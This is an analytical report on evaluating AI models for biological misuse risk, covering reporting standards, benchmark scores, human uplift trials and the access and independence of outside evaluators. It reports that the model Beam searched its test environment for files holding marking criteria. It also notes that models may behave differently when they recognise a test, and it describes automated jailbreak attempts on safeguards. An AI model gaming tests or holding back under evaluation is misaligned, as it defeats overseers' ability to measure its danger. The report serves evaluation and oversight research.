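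A report has to reach the developer early enough to change something, as SecureBio's preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra did. Publishing the report then lets outsiders check the reasoning, but evaluators have to remove details that would help an attacker. In the GPT-5.5 report, SecureBio quoted some of the model's replies but replaced the dangerous goal and the correct answers with general labels, so readers can see how the refusals failed without learning the answers.

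### What STREAM requires a report to disclose

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as the criteria for human graders and those for AI graders, so fewer than 28 apply to any one test.

| Group | What the report should disclose | Why a reader needs it |
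|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The attacker and ability of concern, what score would count as evidence of danger or safety, and a sample question | To judge whether the test bears on the threat |
| Construction and scoring | Number and type of questions, quality checks, and who or what graded the answers | To judge how far chance or poor marking could explain the score |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, and the prompts and tools | To tell a lack of ability from a refusal or a weak attempt |
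| Model performance | Typical scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | To tell a real difference from ordinary variation |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were, how they worked and what they scored, or why there were none | To know what "better than experts" means |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, predictions for later models, time for review, and disagreements | To check whether the evidence could have altered the decision |

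The most demanding item is the score that would count as evidence. Ideally, evaluators should set it before running the test. In the STREAM example, a score below 60% on an easy multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting ability, because beginners with science degrees reach 60%. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that the model has the ability, so further testing is needed. This difference is sensible because an easy test can show that a model lacks expertise much more convincingly than it can show that the model has it.

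The time allowed for review matters because a developer can hardly act on results it receives the night before release. Disagreements are also important, since a single agreed conclusion can hide a specialist's view that the model was dangerous.

A report earns one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and none for the rest. The report itself must contain the required information, even if the benchmark's original paper already does. It may omit hazardous details only if the developer has shown them to an independent body.

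A developer could get full marks on STREAM by fully disclosing a badly designed test, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to decide whether a model is safe. The first version covers only benchmarks, so it doesn't fully address red-teaming or human trials. SecureBio staff helped write STREAM and also built VCT, ABC-Bench and BioTIER. Their experience probably makes the checklist more practical, but the overlap means a few people have shaped both the tests and the standard for reporting them.

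### The Beam report

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, applies many of the same tests to an open-weight model. Beam's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula, a third of the EU threshold. Its developer, Reflection, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 processors for four weeks. Whether Beam exceeds the threshold could therefore depend on how regulators count that stage.

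SecureBio wrote most of the biological benchmarks in the report, but Reflection, Beam's developer, ran them itself on Beam and twelve other open models. This testing was less independent than SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 because Reflection controlled the settings, the runs and the grading.

| Test | Beam's score | Rank among 13 models | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, second version, text questions only | 52% | Joint 3rd | 21.1% |
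| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% | 1st | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 8th | 33% |
| World Class Biology | 37.9% | 8th | 14% |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 82.1% | 11th | – |
| ABC-Bench, screening evasion | 27.9% | 11th | – |
| BioTIER, prompts to refuse | 64.6% | 2nd | – |
| BioTIER, prompts to answer | 97.2% | 13th | – |

Beam's 52% on VCT isn't comparable to GPT-5.5's 52%, because the two models were tested on different sets of questions. Reflection tested Beam on only the 107 questions that don't need images, out of 279 in a newer version. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on all 322 questions of an earlier version, including those with images.

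Small scoring choices also changed other results. Some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, and the scoring software would have treated their answers as missing if Reflection hadn't corrected for it. On fragment design, Beam passed 23 of 28 completed attempts, but Reflection excluded two more that ran out of time. Counting those as failures would lower the score from 82% to 77%. On screening evasion, Beam averaged 27.9% across all tries, but 51.6% when only the best of every three counted. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a good answer.

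Reflection used three AI models to grade World Class Biology, BioTIER and screening evasion. Versions of all three were also being tested, so they helped to grade their own answers. A majority vote on the first two tests limits the effect of one biased grader, but outside graders would have been better. Beam also searched its test environment for files that might contain the marking criteria. It found nothing useful, but in a less secure test it could have found the criteria and used them to cheat.

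Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model adds no material risk compared with similar open-weight models. Beam scored highest on the test about worrying pathogens, but four other models scored within about a percentage point of it. A highly capable model can therefore still be rated "Limited", because the rating also depends on how capable other companies' released models are.

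Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific background. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, another open model, and each had five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus. They did no laboratory work. An expert marked the plans using a scheme from Nemesys Insights, a company that also helped develop the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of ten Beam users and eight of ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

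The trial cannot establish the report's conclusion that neither model gives beginners material uplift, because no group worked without a model for comparison. With ten people in each group, the trial could also easily have missed a benefit that only a few users would get. The result is at most weak evidence that Beam helped less than Kimi K3, and that difference came mostly from one person.

Gray Swan, an outside security company, tested Beam's safeguards with an automated attacker that tried each biological scenario up to 200 times. An attempt counted as a success if the answer scored at least 13 of 18 points on a marking scheme. Attempts rarely succeeded, and fewer than half the scenarios had any success. A low success rate per attempt can still mean success in many scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 45% of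 the time.

The report gives a total of 50 biological scenarios, but its breakdown by subject adds up to 150. STREAM requires reports to state how many items a test used. Readers would find it easier to resolve the discrepancy if Reflection applied this requirement to safeguard tests as well. Gray Swan's results apply only while Beam's original refusal training is intact.

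## What the test results say about real-world danger

Beam and GPT-5.5 both outscored human experts on biology tests, but an attacker would have to do much more than answer questions correctly.

### From a test score to an attack

To cause harm, a person has to learn which agent to use and how scientists handle it, write a workable plan, gain enough laboratory skill, get materials and equipment, produce enough of the agent, and release it. Each kind of test covers a different part of this sequence.

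| Step | Tests that observe it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Benchmarks such as VCT; trials in which beginners answer test questions | Whether the person can use the answer |
| Planning | Trials in which experts grade written plans | Whether the plan would work |
| Laboratory skill | Trials in a physical laboratory | Work with dangerous agents |
| Materials | Written plans; computer tasks such as evading DNA screening | Real purchases |
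| Production | Laboratory trials, on a small scale and with harmless substitutes | Larger quantities; makeshift equipment |
| Release | Written plans | Any practical attempt |

No ethical trial could go as far as releasing a pathogen, so someone has to estimate the remaining risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift for beginners. One plausible reason is that part of that likelihood comes from skilled people and laboratory accidents, which help for beginners would not affect. The forecast is a collective opinion, but it suggests that even a large uplift in a trial would not raise the overall danger by the same factor.

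Somebody also has to want to carry out an attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that successful attacks are extremely rare, and that people with the motive seldom have the expertise and resources. That rare combination partly explains why there have been so few attacks, but a model that supplied the missing expertise would make it more common.

### Beginners answering test questions

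The largest measured benefits come from work done entirely on a computer, or "in silico". In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners problems from eight benchmarks. The beginners could use only the internet for some problems, but for others they also had several leading language models from 2025.

| Test | Beginners, internet only | Beginners with models | Experts, internet only |
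|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Zhang and colleagues describe beginners with models as 4.16 times more accurate overall, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That number is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with a model divided by the odds without one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. This is still a large effect, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

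Beginners with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. On the fourth, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the experts scored 32.5% and the beginners 25.3%. These comparisons have several weaknesses. Ten people without a science background did all the written and multiple-choice tests, switching between the two conditions from task to task, and another 47 people with some scientific and programming background did the coding and longer problem-solving tasks. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some participants had worked on testing language models before, so they may have been better than ordinary beginners at getting help from one.

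The models often scored higher alone than beginners did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of beginners who could consult models. A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate how well a beginner will do with its help, even when the task is just to answer the benchmark's own questions.

Models brought no benefit in Long-Form Virology, where all the participants received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the task one of reading rather than searching. If so, part of what models offer beginners is help finding the right source. The result is tentative, however, because the team accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

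### Beginners writing attack plans

Writing a plan takes much more than answering one question well. The largest attempt to measure that further step is Amazon's trial, in which Gupta and colleagues had experts grade beginners' plans. Of its 527 participants, 139 worked on biology. Ninety of these first wrote a plan using ordinary internet search, and the other 49 used an unnamed pre-release model from the start. The next day, 45 of the 90 revised their plans with the model's help.

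Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard for material uplift. The model had to raise scores on at least one measure, such as accuracy or the estimated chance of success, by at least a tenth of the scale. The increase had to be statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and it had to appear both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised old ones. No biology measure met this standard. The experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of the biology plans written with its help. On average, they estimated about a 7% chance that such a plan would deliver a weapon and a 2.6% chance that it would cause mass casualties.

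This is reassuring evidence about that model, but the rule could miss help that matters. A model that greatly improved first drafts but not revisions would not qualify, although an attacker could use it for the first draft. The grades were also educated guesses, since nobody carried out any of the plans. The Beam trial is more recent but provides less evidence about uplift, because it had no group working without a model.

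### Beginners in a laboratory

In two published trials, beginners did the physical work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1. Over about three days, they tried to insert DNA into common laboratory bacteria and get the bacteria to make a harmless protein.

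On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about 26% of the time. After the second attempt, four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The total for the other group is unclear, because the paper gives it as three but its account of the two attempts adds up to two. Scientists also helped anyone who got stuck, so the trial did not show what people could do with only a model or the internet.

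Romero-Severson and colleagues presented the work as a pilot, and its most useful findings are about how the models' help went wrong. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features often gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Text answers from o1 avoided this problem, but users found them so long that reading them slowed the experiment.

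People usually cite the larger trial when they argue that chatbots don't help beginners in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Participants had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, though half studied or worked in biological fields. They came to a well-equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

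The participants worked alone on five tasks that resembled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

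| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main measure. This result illustrates why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term, since the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support.

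### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

The two percentages are based on only nine people who finished. If one more person with a model had finished, the groups would have been nearly equal, at 5 of 77 and 5 of 76. The 95% interval for the ratio between the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting a beginner's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by as much as 2.6.

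A larger trial would narrow that range. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without models and p₂ the rate with them. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%,

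n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.00436 ≈ 317

or roughly 320 people in each group. This assumes a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit and replaces 1.96 with 1.645, so they would have needed about 250.

| True effect of models | Success rate with models | People per group, two-sided test | People per group, one-sided test |
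|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 9.2% | about 1,600 | about 1,300 |
| Double | 13.2% | about 320 | about 250 |
| Triple | 19.8% | about 100 | about 80 |

With groups of 76 and 77 people, the trial had a good chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success but, by the team's own calculation, only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. Hong and colleagues had reason to think their groups were large enough, because their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Outside experts and experienced forecasters had predicted rates of 12% and 27%, which were also much higher than the trial produced, because the tasks turned out to be far harder than expected.

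The other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of assembling DNA.

None of these results is conclusive. The difference in the cell-growing task was significant only among people with good attendance, and excluding the others weakens random assignment's protection against bias. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each measures a distinct skill. If models had no effect, four independent tests would still have produced at least one significant benefit by chance about 19% of the time.

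The team also combined all five tasks in a statistical model to use more of the data. They estimated that language models would raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect is beneficial. The team chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it is still the best available estimate from the trial. It suggests that a very large effect on individual tasks is unlikely.

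The combined analysis estimated that the models improved beginners' success at completing the three core tasks by a factor of only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A benefit of 1.4 at each of three steps would multiply to about 2.7. The combined benefit was probably smaller because the models helped most with growing cells, which more than half the beginners could do anyway, and least with assembling DNA, where many people failed.

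### Why the results are already out of date

When the trial began in June 2025, participants had models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available several weeks later. The results came out in February 2026, and two months after that SecureBio was testing GPT-5.5, which did considerably better than o3 on the virology test. The Los Alamos pilot was further behind. It tested o1, and OpenAI had already released o3 and GPT-5 by the time the paper appeared in December 2025.

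Much of this delay is hard to avoid. Participants in the larger trial attended 37 sessions on average and together spent nearly 23,000 hours in the laboratory. A trial of the same length with 320 people in each group would need about 95,000 hours. Organisers also have to recruit and train people, get ethical approval, check samples and analyse the data.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' conversations with the models in the old trial. The models often gave incorrect advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them. When the team examined a 2026 model, it recommended the correct ones, which gives some idea of what a newer model might change.

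Joe Torres, who co-led the original trial, similarly says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong. Hong and colleagues had also found signs of this, since people with access to models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

This matters because a lack of manual skill and bad advice would produce the same failure rate, but better models can correct bad advice and can do much less about a lack of manual skill. The analysis doesn't show how many more beginners would have succeeded with correct advice, though. Someone who picks the right fragments still has to join them, and a person with a 2026 model might fail at the next step instead.

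### What benchmarks can and cannot tell

Because laboratory trials are slow, most judgements about new models rest on benchmarks. In a review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight developers' biological tests. Automatically scored benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

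Many of these benchmarks were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the results to separate stronger models from weaker ones. Of the three that developers used most, only SecureBio's virology test still had much room left in mid-2025. By 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61% on it without human help, according to Hindustan Times. Those scores are far enough below the maximum that the test can still be used to rank models.

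A model can also score high because of contamination, meaning it saw the questions or answers during training. A few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data early on one of those benchmarks. Developers may have collected the same questions as training data. Keeping questions private reduces this problem but makes it harder for outsiders to check their quality.

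That kind of secrecy was already a problem when Ho and Berg wrote. In a planning trial for Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic said that a fivefold improvement over the internet-only group would indicate significant additional risk. The internet-only group scored 25%, so the warning level would have been 125%. The scoring scheme might have allowed scores above 100%, but Anthropic had not published the scheme or the highest possible score, although these details would hardly help an attacker.

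Some benchmarks are also poor imitations of the work they represent. In one common benchmark, the model has to find errors inserted into published laboratory instructions. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct version. They consider the virology test much more informative because it covers practical problems whose answers are hard to find online. Like STREAM, they treat a low benchmark score as much stronger evidence than a high one.

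*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is a review mainly about the gap between these scores and an estimate of real-world risk. When Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who worked in biodefence for many years, asked AI agents to check the facts in his draft, nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject. By contrast, about 90% of the participants with models in the study by Zhang and colleagues gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison doesn't show that safeguards have improved.

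#### Skill that people learn by doing

Sceptics most often object that no written test can measure manual skill. Ho and Berg accept this but think people may exaggerate the importance of manual skill, since virologists don't seem to rank it far above the other obstacles. SecureBio staff Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society shouldn't rely on beginners' inexperience for protection.

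The laboratory trial's results partly support both sides. Growing cells depends heavily on skills that students normally learn from a mentor, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet 55% of the beginners managed it with only the internet, far more than the team had thought likely for this kind of task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, so much supposedly unwritten skill seems to be available on video. However, over 90% of participants failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, even though somebody else had equipped the laboratory.

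#### Beginners or experts

Nearly all the human evidence here concerns beginners, but the definition of a beginner varies between studies, so a result for one group may not hold for another. Amazon required at least one college course in the subject. Los Alamos recruited national laboratory staff who had never done this kind of work, and the benchmark study included people with backgrounds in English and philosophy.

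Beginners are a natural group to test because there are many of them and because developers' lower thresholds mostly concern people with little training. But they may also benefit least from AI. Hong and colleagues suggest that someone who already knows the field can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which most beginners can't do. Chan and colleagues note that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. For instance, a trained microbiologist with no background in viruses might need only the kind of specialist advice that models already give well.

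If that is right, a model could become dangerous in the hands of trained people while trials with beginners still show almost no effect. Far fewer people have such training, but they start much closer to success. SecureBio's view that GPT-5.5 might help experienced users more than beginners is consistent with this, although it doesn't come from a trial.

### Do the scores overstate or understate the danger?

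The case that test scores overstate the danger is strong for beginners using 2025 models. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet laboratory trial participants who could use o3 every day completed the core tasks, as a group, no more often than people without it. They also had advantages that an attacker working alone would lack. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, let them practise each stage separately, and simplified some of the work.

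The results may also understate the danger, because participants didn't make full use of the models. Two in five participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. Some barely used the models. Beginners in the benchmark study also scored below the models they were consulting, which suggests that they left a lot of help unused. Chan and colleagues add that a model can be more capable when software lets it plan, use other tools and act on the results. A determined attacker could also spend much longer than eight weeks and might be more persistent than a paid volunteer.

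In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, which counts against the simplest version of this argument. The comparison is imperfect, since people who were struggling may have asked more questions. But it suggests that telling beginners to use a chatbot more would not have been enough, and that they would have needed a better chatbot or more skill in using the one they had.

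The two readings are compatible. A benchmark score can overstate how much a given model helps a beginner today, while a trial understates how much next year's model will help, or what a trained biologist could do with the same model. For people new to laboratory work using mid-2025 models, the trials deserve more weight than the scores, and they suggest a modest benefit at most on a typical task. They provide very little evidence about trained biologists, and they are a weak guide to models that no longer make the mistakes that held the participants back.

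Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would help distinguish between the explanations. Many more people with models should now finish the core tasks if bad advice was the main obstacle in 2025, but the results should barely change if the obstacle was manual skill. Ho and Berg suggest running such studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of before every release. But another trial with about 75 people in each group could still easily miss a doubling, so a second finding of "no significant difference" would not show that the newer models are safe.

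## Access, independence and capacity of outside evaluators

Any finding that a model is safe depends on what the developer let the testers use. A team with one week to test a model that refuses most hazardous questions may miss a dangerous ability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a developer can grant or withhold: use of the model, information about it, and time.

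### What testers can do with the model

Outside testers often get only "black-box" access, which lets them send the model prompts and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds a limited ability to look inside the model or retrain it. With "white-box" access, testers can freely examine and change its internal workings. Black-box access varies a great deal, because the developer can remove some or all of the safeguards before testing.

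| What the developer provides | What testers can do | What they miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product, safeguards on | See what an ordinary user would get | Whether the safeguards work together |
| Outer filters off | See the model's own response | Whether the filter or the model stopped a request |
| "Helpful-only" version, with no refusal training | Measure ability on hazardous tasks | What the model could do for someone who got past its refusals |
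| The model's written reasoning | See how it reached an answer | Whether a poor answer came from ignorance or from holding back |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model on their own data | What a modified version could do |
| Answer probabilities | Calculate how likely a given answer is | Dangerous answers that appear only rarely |
| Full internal workings | Look for knowledge that the model doesn't show | Abilities that no prompt happened to bring out |

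Testers can easily miss dangerous answers that a model gives only rarely. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 1,000 attempts, testers who ask it 100 times have about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). They would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the developer shows them the model's next-token probabilities, they can calculate the chance of a short answer directly. This helps less with long answers, because the model can word them in far more ways.

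Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets white-box access to it, so an evaluator limited to black-box access before release has fewer ways to test the model than its future users will. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially valuable for these models, and for closed models that customers can fine-tune through the developer's service.

Giving evaluators deeper access creates risks for the developer. Answer probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. A helpful-only version would be useful to an attacker who stole it, and evaluators who work for several companies could carry trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the parameters on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts, and recording what they do.

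### Information and time

Testers also need facts that they can't get from the model's answers. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds: the model's training data, the developer's deployment plans, the results of the developer's own tests, and how the safeguards work. The training data matters particularly for biology, because testers who know that a developer removed certain papers can check whether the model becomes dangerous once a search tool supplies them.

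The amount of information developers share with outside evaluators can vary widely. OpenAI once told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. For METR's review of a 2025 risk report, Anthropic provided much more, including unredacted internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. That review concerned the risk of sabotage by AI models, not biology.

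Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests, because they lack the time to design new ones or repeat those that fail. In every documented case, testers had less than the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests.

| Model | Outside testers | Time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, not specifically on biology | Less than a week | Pre-release |
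| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, on biology | 6 weekdays | Two checkpoints, filter off, trained refusals still in place |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (autumn 2026) | SecureBio, on biology | 15 weekdays to the final report | Several versions, with and without outer filters |

Longer testing delays the release, and a developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days, so the version that testers started with may differ from the one it releases. One way to handle this is to test the newer version too. OpenAI supplied a new version of GPT-6.2 Astra after the preliminary findings, and SecureBio tested it before the release.

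Time, information and access to the model can partly make up for one another. For example, access to the probabilities a model assigns to its answers lets testers reach a reliable estimate with fewer runs, which helps if they have little time. But a team with five days can make little use of extensive internal documents, and documentation won't reveal an ability that the developer never noticed.

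### Three levels for the EU Code

The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match each to a standard mentioned in the Code.

| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including a helpful-only version, filters off and written reasoning | Topics in the training data, basic settings, statements about internal results, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
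| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, answer probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds tool settings and detailed internal test methods | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | Adds full internal workings and full access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data and complete internal reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" methods |

SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 fell short of even AL1, the lowest access level, because it lasted only six weekdays and used versions of the model that still refused requests. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might be enough for a minor update, but suggest AL3 where the decision to release a model depends on the result. By their standard, a law that let an outside test block a release would call for AL3, which is far more access than any outside biological tester is publicly known to have had.

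The levels are one team's reading of an ambiguous text. They are based on public information about what developers provide, so private arrangements may give evaluators better access. OpenAI and Anthropic have already done some of what AL2 requires by giving the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters, along with details of how the filters work and their known weaknesses. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

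### Rigour and secrecy

The most informative biological test questions are often the most dangerous to publish, because a question about a difficult step, together with its answer, can help someone complete that step. Evaluators therefore keep their best material private or use less hazardous substitutes, which makes the results harder for outsiders to judge. Ho and Berg, who reviewed developers' biological tests for Epoch AI, could analyse the publicly described benchmarks most clearly because those usually come with sample questions.

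Publishing a test also makes it less reliable. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, is the first benchmark from a partnership between CAISI, the federal testing centre, and the company Scale AI. A Scale executive told FedScoop that models become too closely fitted to widely distributed tests, so the partners made sure no model had seen these questions. Scale has since run about 30 leading models on them.

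Developers may see test questions that are kept from the public. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally sends the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Some developers also run SecureBio's virology test themselves, so they must have the questions. An evaluator can limit the damage by regularly replacing questions, or by holding back a second set and checking whether the model does noticeably worse on it. But writing new questions takes expert time, and the old and new versions of a test may not be equally hard.

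A trustworthy third party can check a private test on behalf of readers who can't check it themselves. McCaslin and colleagues already allow developers to withhold hazardous details from a report if an independent body has seen them. This works only if the body has biologists who can tell good test questions from bad ones, and many biologists with that skill also write the tests.

Some of the knowledge relevant to biological testing is classified. Governments may know which technical problems held back past weapons programmes, and a good test would measure whether a model can solve them, so the questions might be secret too. The American order of June 2026 already uses a classified benchmark for hacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises that order because the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which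 models meet it, leaving no outside expert to catch its errors. A classified biological test would have the same weakness. A developer whose model failed it might also learn too little to fix the model.

Even a secret and well-designed test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that earlier joint work with OpenAI demonstrated that this awareness affects behaviour. In a biological test, a model might refuse more often than it would with ordinary users, or give worse answers than it could. Testers can make their prompts look more like real requests and check the model's written reasoning or internal workings for signs of holding back, which is another reason to want more than black-box access.

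### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

An outside evaluator can test a closed model before release only while the developer cooperates, which gives the developer some influence even if it doesn't pay the evaluator. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, but developers have given it access and tokens, which let it use their models for free. A developer that disliked METR's conclusions could stop providing access.

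The criteria for evaluators in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) include expertise in testing leading models and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture fits the independence criterion poorly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. An evaluator with such business could lose it, as well as the evaluation fee, by writing a harsh report.

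SecureBio has a different kind of conflict, because it may have to judge conclusions that rest on its own tests. *SecureBio*, an unofficial online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists several of the report's biological tests as SecureBio's joint work, some of them with the consultancy Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science. SecureBio now also reviews Anthropic's conclusions about biological risk. With so few specialists in the field, a rule against all such overlaps could leave nobody qualified to do the review.

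Developers often set the scope as well. Hindustan Times describes a $50,000 programme in which OpenAI invites vetted applicants to try to break its biological safeguards. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but OpenAI decides who may take part and what counts as a break. Developers also write the thresholds that test results are supposed to inform. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may already give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. The same evidence might have met the old one.

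Government institutes are financially independent of developers, but they depend on politicians. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White*, 2026). Critics quoted in the article fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

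The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a partial remedy: the US Defense Department would appoint some government-funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess AI evaluations. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Outside organisations run these centres for the government under long-term agreements that restrict work for others, so the centres don't need developers' money. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, which would keep the extra cost manageable.

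That proposal concerns hacking, and its examples are centres with experience in AI and cybersecurity. A biological version would need centres that employ biologists. Los Alamos is one such federally funded centre, and it has already studied how OpenAI's models help people in a laboratory. But it did so with OpenAI's cooperation, so public funding alone would not guarantee access to models before release.

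| Kind of evaluator | Who pays | Who controls the scope | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hired by a developer, such as Accenture | The developer | The developer and the company, by agreement | Limited rights so far; terms still developing |
| Non-profit that takes no fee, such as METR at Anthropic | Its own funders | METR, within agreed access | METR, apart from narrow redactions |
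| Government institute, such as CAISSI | Taxpayers | The institute, within voluntary agreements | The government |
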